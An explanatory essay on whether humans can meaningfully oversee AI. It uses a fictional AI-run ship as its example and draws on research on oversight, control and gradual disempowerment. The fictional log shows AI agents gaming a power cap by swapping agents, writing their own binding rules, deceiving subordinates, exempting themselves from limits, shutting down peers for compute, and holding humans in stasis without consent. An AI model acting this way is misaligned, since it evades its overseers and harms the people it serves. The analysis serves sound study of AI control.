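# Can people carried as cargo on an AI-run ship still oversee their own voyage?

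## The scenario and what overseeing a ship requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system, judge what it does and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power, industrial production and autonomous weapons. Oversight has become more pressing because machines can now do more between human checks, and some AI systems take many steps on their own. Each step a machine takes over leaves the supervisor with less to do and often with less information to judge by.

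A ship run entirely by AI is the extreme case of that process. Machines steer and repair it, keep watch, assign the work and keep the people alive. The people are cargo, either asleep in the hold or awake and convinced they are in charge because the machines have told them so. Do they still oversee their own voyage? No such ship exists, but the same question applies to a society that has handed its farms, power stations and offices to AI and lives on what they produce.

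There are three main answers. The first is that people in the hold oversee nothing. The second is that they oversee the voyage well enough if their instructions bind the machines, whoever does the work. The third is that steering matters less than it seems, and that a voyage that goes well for those aboard is a good one whoever steers. It is hard to tell how far these views conflict without defining "oversight". This report uses a demanding definition, under which oversight is meaningful when people know enough about what a system does to judge it and can change what it does in time, so that the outcome depends on their decision.

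An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, often without a person approving each step. Its system prompt is the set of standing written instructions it receives before any task. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts, which people or other programs can read. An agent is aligned with the people it works for to the extent that pursuing its own goals also serves theirs.

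### A ship with everyone asleep

The thought experiment is written as a log of one AI agent's chain of thought during the first fifty-eight seconds of its existence. The agent is an "Operator", one of thousands aboard, and its job is to read sensor data for a patch of near-empty space at the edge of the solar system. It reports to an AI middle manager, Coordinator 88γ, which reports to AI officers under an AI captain. One long system prompt governs them all. Its rules are numbered (SP1, SP3 and so on), and in those written by humans, the reason comes before the duty.

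Little happens in that patch of space, so the Operator has computing time to spare and asks for more work. The Coordinator sends it part of a large design job. The ship will soon reach an asteroid with almost a quarter of the ship's mass, and the plan is to use it to enlarge one of the ship's computing towers. The Operator notes that this might raise the machines' combined computing power to an unsafe level. To check whether the humans' welfare justifies the risk, it asks for the data feed from the cargo hold. A security agent refuses. The Operator then reasons that a higher-level agent with more information would already have caught any breach of the rules, and it starts work.

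The job is too big for a single Operator. In the ship's shared files it finds a message board where thousands of other Operators with the same problem have begun to compare notes. The Coordinator invented the engineering officer who supposedly ordered the design, and other Operators have received orders under other invented names. The Operators on the board conclude that the Coordinator is misaligned. A rule in the system prompt provides for a vote in such cases, so they hold one. The Coordinator loses and stops running, and the Operator who wrote this log wins its post.

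The agent's new post as Coordinator gives it access to information about what the ship carries, which it learns for the first time. About 3.4 billion people lie in stasis in the hold. They did not consent to being there, and no human began the voyage. The ship left a few years ago, after older generations of AI had made Earth unfit for human life. The people who resisted are dead. The current captain has been in command for seventeen days, and no human created the officers. Stasis has killed under 2 per cent of the passengers, which could still mean tens of millions of deaths. Simulations keep the minds of the rest comfortable and occupied. The Coordinator briefly considers whether something has gone wrong, decides that all of this serves human flourishing, and returns to the computing tower. Its last act is to start a new Operator, whose log opens with the same words.

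### How each rule holds while control goes

The Operator never knowingly breaks a rule. Most of the rules are sensible ones that a careful engineer might write, so they are worth examining one at a time.

SP3 requires agents to assess their own intelligence regularly, stay under a set benchmark, and draw no more than 1,000 watts on a sixty-second average. The Operator notices that the average need not be a rolling one, so it can draw more than 1,000 watts if it shuts down or hands over to a new agent before its minute is up. At one point it peaks at 3,804 watts. The limit allows 60,000 joules over sixty seconds, which an agent drawing 3,804 watts would use in just under sixteen seconds. If the clock restarts with each new agent, so does the allowance. The cap also applies to each agent separately, while thousands of them are working on the same design.

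SP5 requires the machines to pace their own progress for safety, and it overrides every other rule except SP1, the rule on human flourishing. The Operator applies SP5 rather well at first. It sees that the rule covers the whole swarm of agents and that a new computing tower might breach it. Then it fails to get the facts, assumes that someone above it has them, and distinguishes designing a tower from building one. Every agent working on the design can make the same distinction. After its promotion, the same agent orders the work to continue because SP1 depends on it, and the exception for SP1 then leaves SP5 with no effect.

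SP4 concerns readable reasoning. Each agent must save its whole chain of thought, in plain English, to a database where humans can evaluate it in real time. The Operator complies to the letter, and remarks in passing that it doubts any human is listening. SP4 obliges the agents to write so that people could read, and obliges nobody to read. (The database is "write-only", which taken literally means that nobody could read from it anyway.)

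SP10 restricts communication between agents because large groups of them might conspire. Agents must not communicate many-to-many unless absolutely necessary, and then only where humans can find and read the messages. The board shuts out the Coordinators and officers but appears to be open to humans. To make sure, the Operator asks again for access to the hold. It is refused more firmly and drops the matter, reasoning that the humans can look if they want to, but they are unconscious and cannot. The Operator also keeps in reserve the excuse that SP10 covers "agents" and it is an "Operator".

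SP29 creates a different kind of problem because it makes every amendment to the system prompt binding, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The stated reason, that no human engineer can foresee every situation, is true enough. But the Operator finds no trace of SP29 in its own training, a text checker flags the rule as AI-written, and the agent cannot tell whether the rule existed a minute earlier. So the rule that makes AI-written rules binding is itself AI-written, and from then on the system prompt can contain whatever the machines add to it.

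Their additions include SP91, which lets a large enough majority of capable Operators vote to remove a superior, subject to a check against SP1. The rule is written in machine notation. The Operator is unsure whether this counts as plain English under SP4, and settles for "interpretable". Taken alone, the vote is a fair way to hold the Coordinator accountable, since it really had deceived its subordinates, but no humans are among the voters.

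SP258 exempts the winner from the limits on power and intelligence, so the cap in SP3 applies to the Operators but not to the agents that command them. The new Coordinator promptly shuts down a few megawatts' worth of Operators to free computing power for itself. At 1,000 watts each, that is a few thousand agents, possibly including some that had just voted for it.

That leaves SP1, which takes priority over the others and requires the agents always to act with the survival and flourishing of the human race in mind. The new Coordinator finds the people alive, comfortable and on their way to a better planet, if one can be found. It also has an estimate that the half-life of a population in stasis is more than 200 years. Half the passengers could die in stasis over the following centuries, and the agents could still report that they were complying with SP1. SP1 specifies an outcome but lets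 whoever applies it judge whether it has been achieved, and no one has asked the passengers whether they would call this flourishing.

This arrangement has two separate faults. The first is that no human is reading the logs. A dozen engineers with access to them would have closed the loophole in SP3 within a day or so, and SP4 and SP10 would have started to work as intended. The second, which SP29 shows, is that humans have no say over amendments, so even awake readers would only have watched the rules change. Speed is also a problem, because about eighteen seconds pass between the Operator's discovery that its Coordinator may be misaligned and the Operator's own promotion.

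No agent makes the check that the humans cannot make. The Operator defers to the agents above it, assuming they have checked, and this chain of assumptions ends at a captain seventeen days into the job. The agent at the bottom, whose highest duty is human flourishing, has no permission to look at the humans.

A fictional log can include whatever rule failures the plot needs, so this one is not evidence of how real AI agents behave. It does clearly show the difference between a machine following the rules and people keeping control, which are easy to confuse.

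### Three kinds of passenger

Everyone aboard that ship is asleep, and this makes the verdict rather easy. The harder cases are the ones where people are awake.

In the hold case, the people are unconscious or shut away, and the AI acts on rules written earlier. The thought experiment is a harsh version, since the voyage wasn't the passengers' idea and the machines have since added their own rules. In a mild version, the colonists would have chosen the planet, debated and written the system prompt themselves, and entered the hold willingly.

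In the figurehead case, the people are awake and told that they give the instructions, but their instructions do not determine the course. They have a bridge with a wheel and a crew of machines that acknowledges every order. They hold formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the machines hold real authority. The wheel may not be connected to anything, or the orders may pass through so many agents, each with some latitude to interpret them, that the commands reaching the engines do not depend on what the people asked for. The people might not notice their lack of control, even without deliberate deceit.

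In the shipowner case, the people also do none of the work, but their instructions are binding and they can check the result. They are like a merchant ship's owner who has never worked as a sailor but decides where the cargo goes, reads the accounts, can have the hull inspected, and can dismiss the captain.

A figurehead and a shipowner may see the same things from the bridge. Both give orders, hear them acknowledged, and arrive somewhere. They differ in whether the ship would have gone elsewhere on their orders, and whether they could have noticed if it hadn't. A shipowner who never changes the ship's course therefore has little evidence of being more than a figurehead.

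### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do this, they say, a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and they define an overseer as effective if and only if all four are present. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, so their conditions can serve as a test of whether the passengers have meaningful oversight.

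Causal power is the ability to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. How much is sufficient depends on the job. A person who oversees a factory robot might need a stop button, while for an AI tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard its recommendation. Merely watching does not count. Sterz and colleagues also exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to have an effect, such as a dead stop button or human input that a workplace ignores by default. A real option counts even when using it would be a bad idea, such as stopping a whole production line for fun. A ship's wheel therefore gives passengers causal power if it turns the ship, even if using it mid-voyage would be foolish, but not if it moves nothing, however often they use it.

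Epistemic access means knowing enough about one's own situation as a decision-maker: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what means of influence exist, and what would follow from using them. The knowledge can have gaps as long as it is enough for the purpose. Aboard the ship, the main difficulty is knowing what means of influence exist. A figurehead might know the star charts, the reactor temperature and the mass of the next asteroid, and still be wrong about whether orders from the bridge have any effect.

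Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through on it. Exhaustion, drugs, a seizure or boredom can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Having too much to check causes a different problem. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had people from psychology and computer science check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had twenty minutes for 82 answers, about fifteen seconds each. They often set out to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An awake passenger overseeing the machinery of a ship with billions aboard would have much more to check.

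People in stasis have no self-control, and they cannot meet the other requirements for oversight either, because someone who cannot decide anything cannot use power or knowledge. But people can be alert, free and in full control of themselves and still lack both causal power and epistemic access, as a figurehead does.

Fitting intentions are the wish to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone the system affects. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. That person has power, knowledge and self-control, but the oversight still fails. Figureheads may easily pass this part of the test, but however conscientious they are, they have no effect on where the ship goes.

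On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make someone morally responsible, so the paper equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the ship hits something, the figureheads are not responsible for the collision, even though their names are on the orders, because they neither knew what they would have needed to know nor had any means to prevent it. Gaube and colleagues see the same problem in ordinary workplaces, where badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control by assigning people the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

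All four conditions come in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough in the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues mention time as one such circumstance, since the option to override a decision may be useless if it lasts only a split second. The Operators unseated their Coordinator in eighteen seconds, which is longer than that but still too short for a passenger to intervene. Even a passenger who was awake and watching a live feed of every log would have had no causal power over that vote in practice, despite having epistemic access in principle.

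European law makes part of this a duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, guard against over-relying on it, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The duty does not apply yet. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

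### What being in control takes

Sterz and colleagues' test applies to a person who holds a post. One could object that this is too narrow for a ship, because the owner of a merchant ship holds no post aboard and still seems to control the voyage. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly what it is for anybody to be in control. They complain that the literature on "loss of control" to AI seldom establishes what control there is to lose. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that one desires, or a set of such states.

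An "entity" sets the goals, and can be a person, a company or something as loose as a research community. A "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach those goals. When someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, the person is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. The definition doesn't require the entity to do the work or control every part of the system. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

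The clause about foregone conclusions matters because it excludes outcomes that would happen anyway. No one controls the sunrise, for example, because it comes whether they act or not. Similarly, if the figureheads order the ship to a planet it was already heading to, their goal comes true and they may feel very much in control, but they aren't, because the ship would have arrived there without the order.

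Being in control requires four things. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them, since goals fail, circumstances change and people change their minds. A rule made before departure can set a goal for the voyage, but it cannot supply the goal the colonists would want after learning that their chosen planet is barren or that another lies closer.

The system must also contain a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. The figureheads' loop looks complete from the bridge, where they read dials, discuss, give orders and receive acknowledgements, but their orders don't reach the engine. If the machines also control what the dials show, the loop is broken at sensing too, and the figureheads have no way to discover that their orders have no effect.

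Oversight also requires capacity, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety" after the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. The system must have enough range and strength to handle whatever conditions it meets. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Passengers who wake once a century to review the voyage are in roughly the same position as that thermostat. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A ship may have engines that could turn it around but no mechanism for carrying out a passenger's order to turn.

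Finally, the goals of the system's parts must be aligned enough with those of the whole. The paper's running example is a delivery company that sets the routes and offers bonuses, but leaves the driving to the drivers. The company need not care that a driver is learning the guitar, because alignment matters only where their goals interact. The shipowner case depends on the same arrangement, with agents in place of drivers. But tighter alignment usually leaves the parts less free to respond, while more freedom gives them more room to diverge. On the sleeping ship, SP258 resolves this trade-off entirely in favour of freedom for the agents with the most power.

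The definition also makes sense of the odd fact that nobody aboard that ship seems to control it. Operators last a minute, a Coordinator has just lost its post, and captains appear to change often. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. Perhaps no machine seized power on the sleeping ship.

### The three cases on both tests

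Neither paper discusses a ship. The entries below apply the two sets of conditions to the three cases.

| Test | Condition | Hold case | Figurehead case | Shipowner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Causal power | No | No, only pseudo-options | Yes |
| | Epistemic access | No | No, they are wrong about their own role | Yes, if their checks reach far enough |
| | Self-control | No if unconscious, yes if awake behind a locked door | Yes | Yes |
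| | Fitting intentions | None while unconscious | Possibly | Possibly |
| Chin and colleagues | Setting and resetting goals | Set once at most, never reset | They form goals but cannot give them to the ship | Yes |
| | Sensing, deciding and intervening | The machines do it without them | Broken between order and engine | Yes, through the machines |
| | Capacity to meet disturbances | The ship may have it, but they cannot call on it | The ship may have it, but they cannot call on it | Yes, if the ship can carry out their orders under strain |
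| | Aligned subsystems | Only as far as the old rules still fit | Not as a result of their orders | Yes, if instructions bind agents at every level |

The hold and figurehead cases fail both tests, for different reasons. Sleepers lack nearly everything that oversight requires. Figureheads have self-control and may have good intentions, but they can't see what they lack. In one respect, this arguably leaves them worse off than colonists who lie down in the hold, who know that they have stopped steering and can prepare for it.

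The tests give different answers in the mild version of the hold case. For Sterz and colleagues, the colonists oversee nothing once they lose consciousness, whatever they wrote beforehand. Chin and colleagues distinguish being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal, and an entity controls a particular goal if it has a system that can reliably reach it. Colonists who chose their planet and built a dependable ship could qualify on that one goal, much as a person who sets a thermostat and goes to bed is still heating the house. They would not be in control of the voyage in general, because they could not choose again. Control of that one goal matters less the more likely they are to want to choose again, and on a voyage of two centuries it would be surprising if they did not.

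The shipowner case passes both tests, but almost every entry in its column is conditional. The owner's checks must cover the things that matter and must not rely entirely on reports from the agents being inspected. The owner's instructions must bind every Coordinator and Operator, and no equivalent of SP29 may let the agents rewrite them. Whether these conditions hold is a question of fact about a particular ship and its machines, which a definition cannot settle.

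Who the owner is also matters, because Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to somebody and to some level of goal. A hundred people awake on the bridge might be shipowners in the full sense while 3.4 billion others remain in the hold. Waking the others would not be enough to make them shipowners too. The paper lists the inability to come together and choose goals as one way an entity can lose the ability to set them, and several billion newly woken people with no assembly, common language or agreed way to vote would have that problem.

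## The view that people in the hold have no oversight

Suppose a charter let the 3.4 billion sleepers dismiss the captain, rewrite the system prompt and turn the ship round whenever they liked, and the machines would obey at once. These powers would have no effect, because nobody in the hold is awake to give instructions. The ship would keep the course and captain it would have had without the charter.

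On this view, waking the passengers does not help much. If they see only what the machines show them, they cannot tell a good course from a bad one, so they would be sensible to accept the navigator's recommendation. They could insist on a different course, but they would be guessing, and a wrong guess in deep space might kill everyone. If they also cannot steer the ship, their choice makes no difference. A right to give instructions is meaningless when people can neither see nor steer, and being unable to see may be enough to make it so.

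### How ignorance moves the decision

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole try to explain why people at the top of firms and governments control so little of what happens below them. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

Their model has a principal, who is in charge, and an agent, whom she hires to find and carry out a project. There are at least three possible projects, and at first they all look the same to both. At least one would be bad enough that someone who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick at random. Both then investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

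The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. Their interests partly overlap, so the principal can expect αB if the agent's favourite goes ahead, and he can expect βb if hers does. Both α and β are greater than 0 and at most 1, where 1 means that the other side's favourite is as good as one's own.

The principal keeps the formal right to decide throughout. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing and choosing for herself could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

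u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

where g_P(E) is the cost of her effort to find out. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority. They make up a share (1 − E)e of the total, and in each of them his choice goes through with her approval.

The machines on the ship are very good at finding things out, so let e be 0.95. The table shows who decides as the people's own chance of being informed falls.

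| E | People decide | Machines decide, (1 − E)e | Neither is informed | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | Shipowner |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | Figurehead |
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Hold |

The people have the same formal right in every row, yet the machines' share of the decisions doubles between the first row and the last. If anything, the middle row overstates the figureheads' influence, because in the model an informed principal gets her way. If the wheel is disconnected, being informed one time in twenty makes no difference, and the machines decide in 0.95 of cases, the same share as when everyone is asleep.

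The principal also partly chooses E, and good agents give her reason to lower it. She keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit to her, (1 − αe)B. Suppose α is 0.9, so she and the agent largely want the same things. The benefit is then 0.55B with a mediocre agent, whose e is 0.5, but only 0.145B with an agent whose e is 0.95. Passengers who stop checking a competent and friendly crew are therefore responding to a real drop in the value of checking, not being lazy.

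Aghion and Tirole find other factors that have the same effect. A principal with many subordinates can look into each one less, and an urgent decision leaves her little time to check. When several owners share the returns, each gets only a fraction of the benefit of their own checking, so they usually check less (unless each extra bit of effort is so much harder than the last that many small efforts beat one large one). If one passenger caught a mistake, billions would share the benefit.

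An agent may also prefer to keep the principal uninformed. In the model, an agent whom the principal can overrule gains from her knowing more only if β, the share of his own best outcome that he gets from her favourite project, is greater than e. When e is 0.95, that share must exceed 95 per cent before he has any reason to help her understand. An agent who has the formal right to decide, however, loses nothing in the basic model when she learns more. So if the machines' aims differ much from the passengers', the passengers' formal right to overrule them gives the machines a motive to withhold information.

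"No oversight" is too strong for passengers who are awake, have a working veto, and can verify evidence for themselves. Some projects may leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, and the agent may be able to prove which ones they are. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled those projects out, though she still cannot choose among the rest. This does not help sleeping passengers, who cannot refuse.

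The principal can still do well. With α at 0.9, she can expect 0.855B without ever looking, and she saves the effort of looking. But α is fixed in the model, while on a voyage of centuries a great deal depends on what keeps it high.

### What kept institutions on people's side

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People control these systems explicitly, by voting, regulating and choosing what to buy, and the systems could not run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than explicit control to keep the systems serving people, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

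Employers depend on people's labour and pay wages for it. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A shop stocks coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. States need people too, as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A government that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and if a government mistreats its people too badly, its soldiers may refuse to shoot.

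If AI does the work instead, the explicit controls can formally remain while the pressure that supported them disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are skilled, healthy or content, and if its police are automated, it has less reason to fear them. Politicians might still pass laws, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Kulveit and colleagues describe people in this position as nominally holding sovereignty, which is close to the figurehead case.

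They also doubt that one institution would rescue people from another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. The attempt to repair the economy has made the state harder for them to control. This can happen without any machine plotting it, if firms, governments and individuals each take the cheaper or more effective option.

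The closest historical evidence is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income rather than by taxing its people. Such states tend to be more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This only partly supports the argument, because even an oil state needs people to guard its rulers. The full version of the argument, in which institutions need nobody, is a forecast that no country has yet tested.

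The ship is a thought experiment that tests this view. A captain with a human crew has to keep the sailors fed, or there will soon be nobody to work the pumps. The AI-run ship doesn't depend on its passengers, who do no work, pay no taxes and cannot mutiny. The machines could use the power that keeps them alive to run the computing tower instead. The passengers' only protection is SP1, the rule on human flourishing, which the machines themselves interpret.

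The Operators are much better placed to oversee the voyage than the people in the hold, because the Coordinator they voted out had needed their labour. The people have no vote and no labour to withhold. Waking a few passengers and putting them on the bridge would not change this, since the machines would lose nothing by ignoring them.

People without oversight may fare well or badly. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. People in a comfortable hold are relatively disempowered, but they can do nothing to stop their disempowerment from becoming absolute.

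### Passengers on land

The same image appears in writing on national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could give up control through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, until its people are "passengers in an autonomous economy that eludes human management." Firms that refuse AI guidance fall behind firms that accept it. At first the systems write emails and handle paperwork. Later they supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to manage, and people need still more AI to keep up with them. Eventually people depend on the systems as they now depend on the power grid, and have lost the skills to take over.

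The argument about labour from Kulveit and colleagues explains why institutions might stop serving people. Hendrycks and colleagues add a reason why people could not simply take back control. An off switch might still exist and even work, but using it would cut off everyone's livelihood. On the ship, it would also stop the machines that keep the sleepers alive. Even fully informed passengers would then have a legal right to stop the voyage that was nearly useless in practice.

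People in the thought experiment are forced into the hold, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* describes people giving up control gradually, each time to gain efficiency. The gradual version is easier to believe, but it is still a story, and the chapter includes no measure of how far the process has gone or when it becomes irreversible. Some dependence is also harmless. People could not easily give up electricity, but they still decide what to use it for.

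The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of the idea in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote as a forerunner of their own argument. Christiano considered a sudden loss of power unlikely and described two slower routes. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe if the measurements leave out what matters. In the second, training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence until they dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

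The ship's records fit Christiano's first route rather well, since they track deaths in stasis but not what the passengers want. The new Coordinator, which shuts down Operators to free computing power for itself, looks more like his second route, in which greedy patterns seek influence. That is a different worry from gradual disempowerment, which can happen without an influence-seeking machine.

### Shareholders and patients

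This argument may seem to prove too much. Someone with a pension may own shares in hundreds of companies without knowing what any of them did last week. A patient under anaesthetic is, for a few hours, in the same position as people in the hold. Both depend on people who know far more than they do, and it would be odd to say that their rights are therefore worthless.

The usual reply is that their agents can be fired, taken to court and compared unfavorably with rivals. Aghion and Tirole include some of this in their account, where the principal picks from a competitive supply of agents. Shareholders cannot run the firm, but they elect its directors and vote on fundamental changes such as a merger. They may also regain control through a takeover or a proxy fight (a contest for shareholders' votes), much as impeachment can take power back from a president. Principals use these remedies only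 when the damage exceeds their high cost, so agents can get away with small departures from what principals want but risk their jobs with large ones.

The patient has similar protection. They can seek a second opinion or choose another hospital before the operation, and can hire a lawyer afterwards. The surgeon knows this while the patient is unconscious. So a right can matter even while its holder cannot use it, provided that the holder will wake up and be able to find out what happened.

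Passengers on the ship have no such protection. There is no second ship to compare with theirs, no court to hear a complaint, and only machines can vote a superior out. Even if there were a court, suing would achieve little because the machines have no money of their own to pay damages. Aghion and Tirole note that when an agent cannot pay, one school of legal thought holds the principal liable if the principal had the power to intervene. Applied mechanically to the ship, that rule would make the people in the hold liable. They also describe a growing view that liability should take account of who had real authority, which would keep the sleeping passengers from being held liable.

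This reply saves the view in the hold and figurehead cases, but it also narrows it. If replacement, lawsuits and rivals are what protect shareholders, then ignorance alone does not make a right empty. The ignorant party must also have no independent way to discover bad work and no way to act on the discovery. The argument would therefore not apply to an owner who could hire an outside inspector and actually sack the captain, however little that owner knew about engines.

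Shareholders and patients are less certain to keep their protection, which depends on auditors, judges and rival doctors who do not all rely on the agent under suspicion. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on much of the work of courts and officials, and warn that any review of its decisions may need more AI. If the surgeon, the doctor giving the second opinion and the court's expert all relied on the same system, the patient's position would be much closer to the passenger's.

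### Whether everybody would lose power

The economist Tyler Cowen, one of several critics of the disempowerment argument, asks when humans were ever in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that no single body ever had control, but that human preferences, unequally weighted, still had the most influence on what happened. When institutions failed people badly enough, people could change or replace them. This is less control than a captain has, but losing it would still matter.

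Cowen also points out that almost any individual is already powerless against a society united against them, but societies seldom unite like that. He thinks AI systems in China and America would be no more likely to collude, and that they would keep one another in check. Mowshowitz answers that the argument never relied on collusion. Competing AI systems can check one another without any of them looking after people, just as human rivalries have done little for monkeys. He seems right about the argument, but his own case also assumes that owners will release their AI systems to act alone because those who keep control will lose to those who don't. If keeping control puts owners at only a modest disadvantage, much of his case fails.

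Another objection comes from the online discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, where one commenter doubts that the scenario is plausible if engineers can make each AI system do what its designers intend at little extra cost. The commenter argues that people do not want to lose everything, so they could ask their AI what is going to happen and how to prevent it. Others reply that people's wishes conflict. Somebody may want a good future and also want to avoid causing trouble today. If an AI obeys the second wish, its owner can end up in a dreadful situation even though the AI never disobeyed. Obedient AI would therefore give people a better chance of noticing the danger, but it would not guarantee that they act on it.

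The most damaging criticism accepts much of the argument but disputes who would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets aside the danger of misaligned AI and agrees that states may stop caring about citizens whose labour has no value. But it argues that this would concentrate power among capital owners, executives and officials. The writer finds little reason to think that all humans would lose power, and cannot see how the leaders of the dominant states and AI companies would lose theirs.

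A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that shareholders can profit without understanding what their companies do. One of the paper's co-authors had said that he had very little sense of what his stocks were doing, and that many chief executives did not understand most of what went on in their companies. The commenter agreed, but noted that companies still make money for their owners. AI-run companies would presumably do the same, so something else would have to go wrong before the owners lost out too. The commenter asked for a concrete story, plausible at every step, in which power ended up with machines rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

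The co-author conceded that the argument needed a clearer account of how gradual disempowerment relates to an outright AI takeover, and that he cared about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely. He could still picture serious disempowerment without a takeover. He expected the critic's assumption about AI rights to fail first, which matters because an AI system that could own property would not need shareholders.

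David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, answered with historical examples in an interview with Wiblin. He said English aristocrats could see industry growing around them but still mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who had once owned everything became figureheads. The aristocrats are the better example because they kept their property but still lost their importance. By contrast, Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of power.

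The critics currently have the stronger argument about whether every human would lose power, since nobody has yet given the step-by-step account the commenter asked for. But that question matters less to most of the passengers than it might seem. If a few hundred owners and officials stay on the bridge and can still steer the ship, the billions of people in the hold have no more say over the voyage than they would if machines were steering.

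## The view that binding instructions are oversight enough

Even the few hundred owners who might keep their power would not steer the ship themselves. They would tell machines where to go and leave the rest to them. On one view, that is all the control anyone needs. A merchant ship's owner doesn't need to know how to plot a course or repair a pump. The helmsman steers the ship but has no say in its destination. If the owner sends it to Rotterdam, it goes there, and if she changes her mind halfway, it turns round.

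People can control work without doing it themselves. Hiring help or buying a machine doesn't in itself reduce their control, and a general has more control over a battle than a private does. Someone can also take part in the work and have very little control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions a person whose whole task is to push a button when a light goes on. That person is "in the loop" for every decision, but has too little information and too few options to influence any of them.

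### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were writing about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but engineers and policy-makers had no detailed theory of what that meant. The two philosophers based their theory on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument, from the debate about free will, that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that mechanism and derive two necessary conditions for control.

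Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The test is whether the system would respond appropriately if those reasons or facts were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. By the same test, a ship tracks its passengers' reasons only if it would have gone elsewhere if they had had good reason to want that.

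Tracking is possible through any number of devices and layers of software, as long as the system still responds to the person's reasons. A captain, several officers and thousands of Operators therefore do not in themselves prevent it.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, or is in a position to, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody meets both requirements, so nobody has control.

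Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The account is therefore more favourable to the mild hold case than Sterz and colleagues' test, on which oversight ends when the colonists lose consciousness. Colonists who understood their ship and knowingly went to sleep are responsible for leaving it unattended. The ship may also still track the reasons they had at departure, for as long as those remain the relevant ones. The harsh version fails both conditions because no agent finds out what the sleepers want, no human began the voyage, and no living person understands the machines that now run it.

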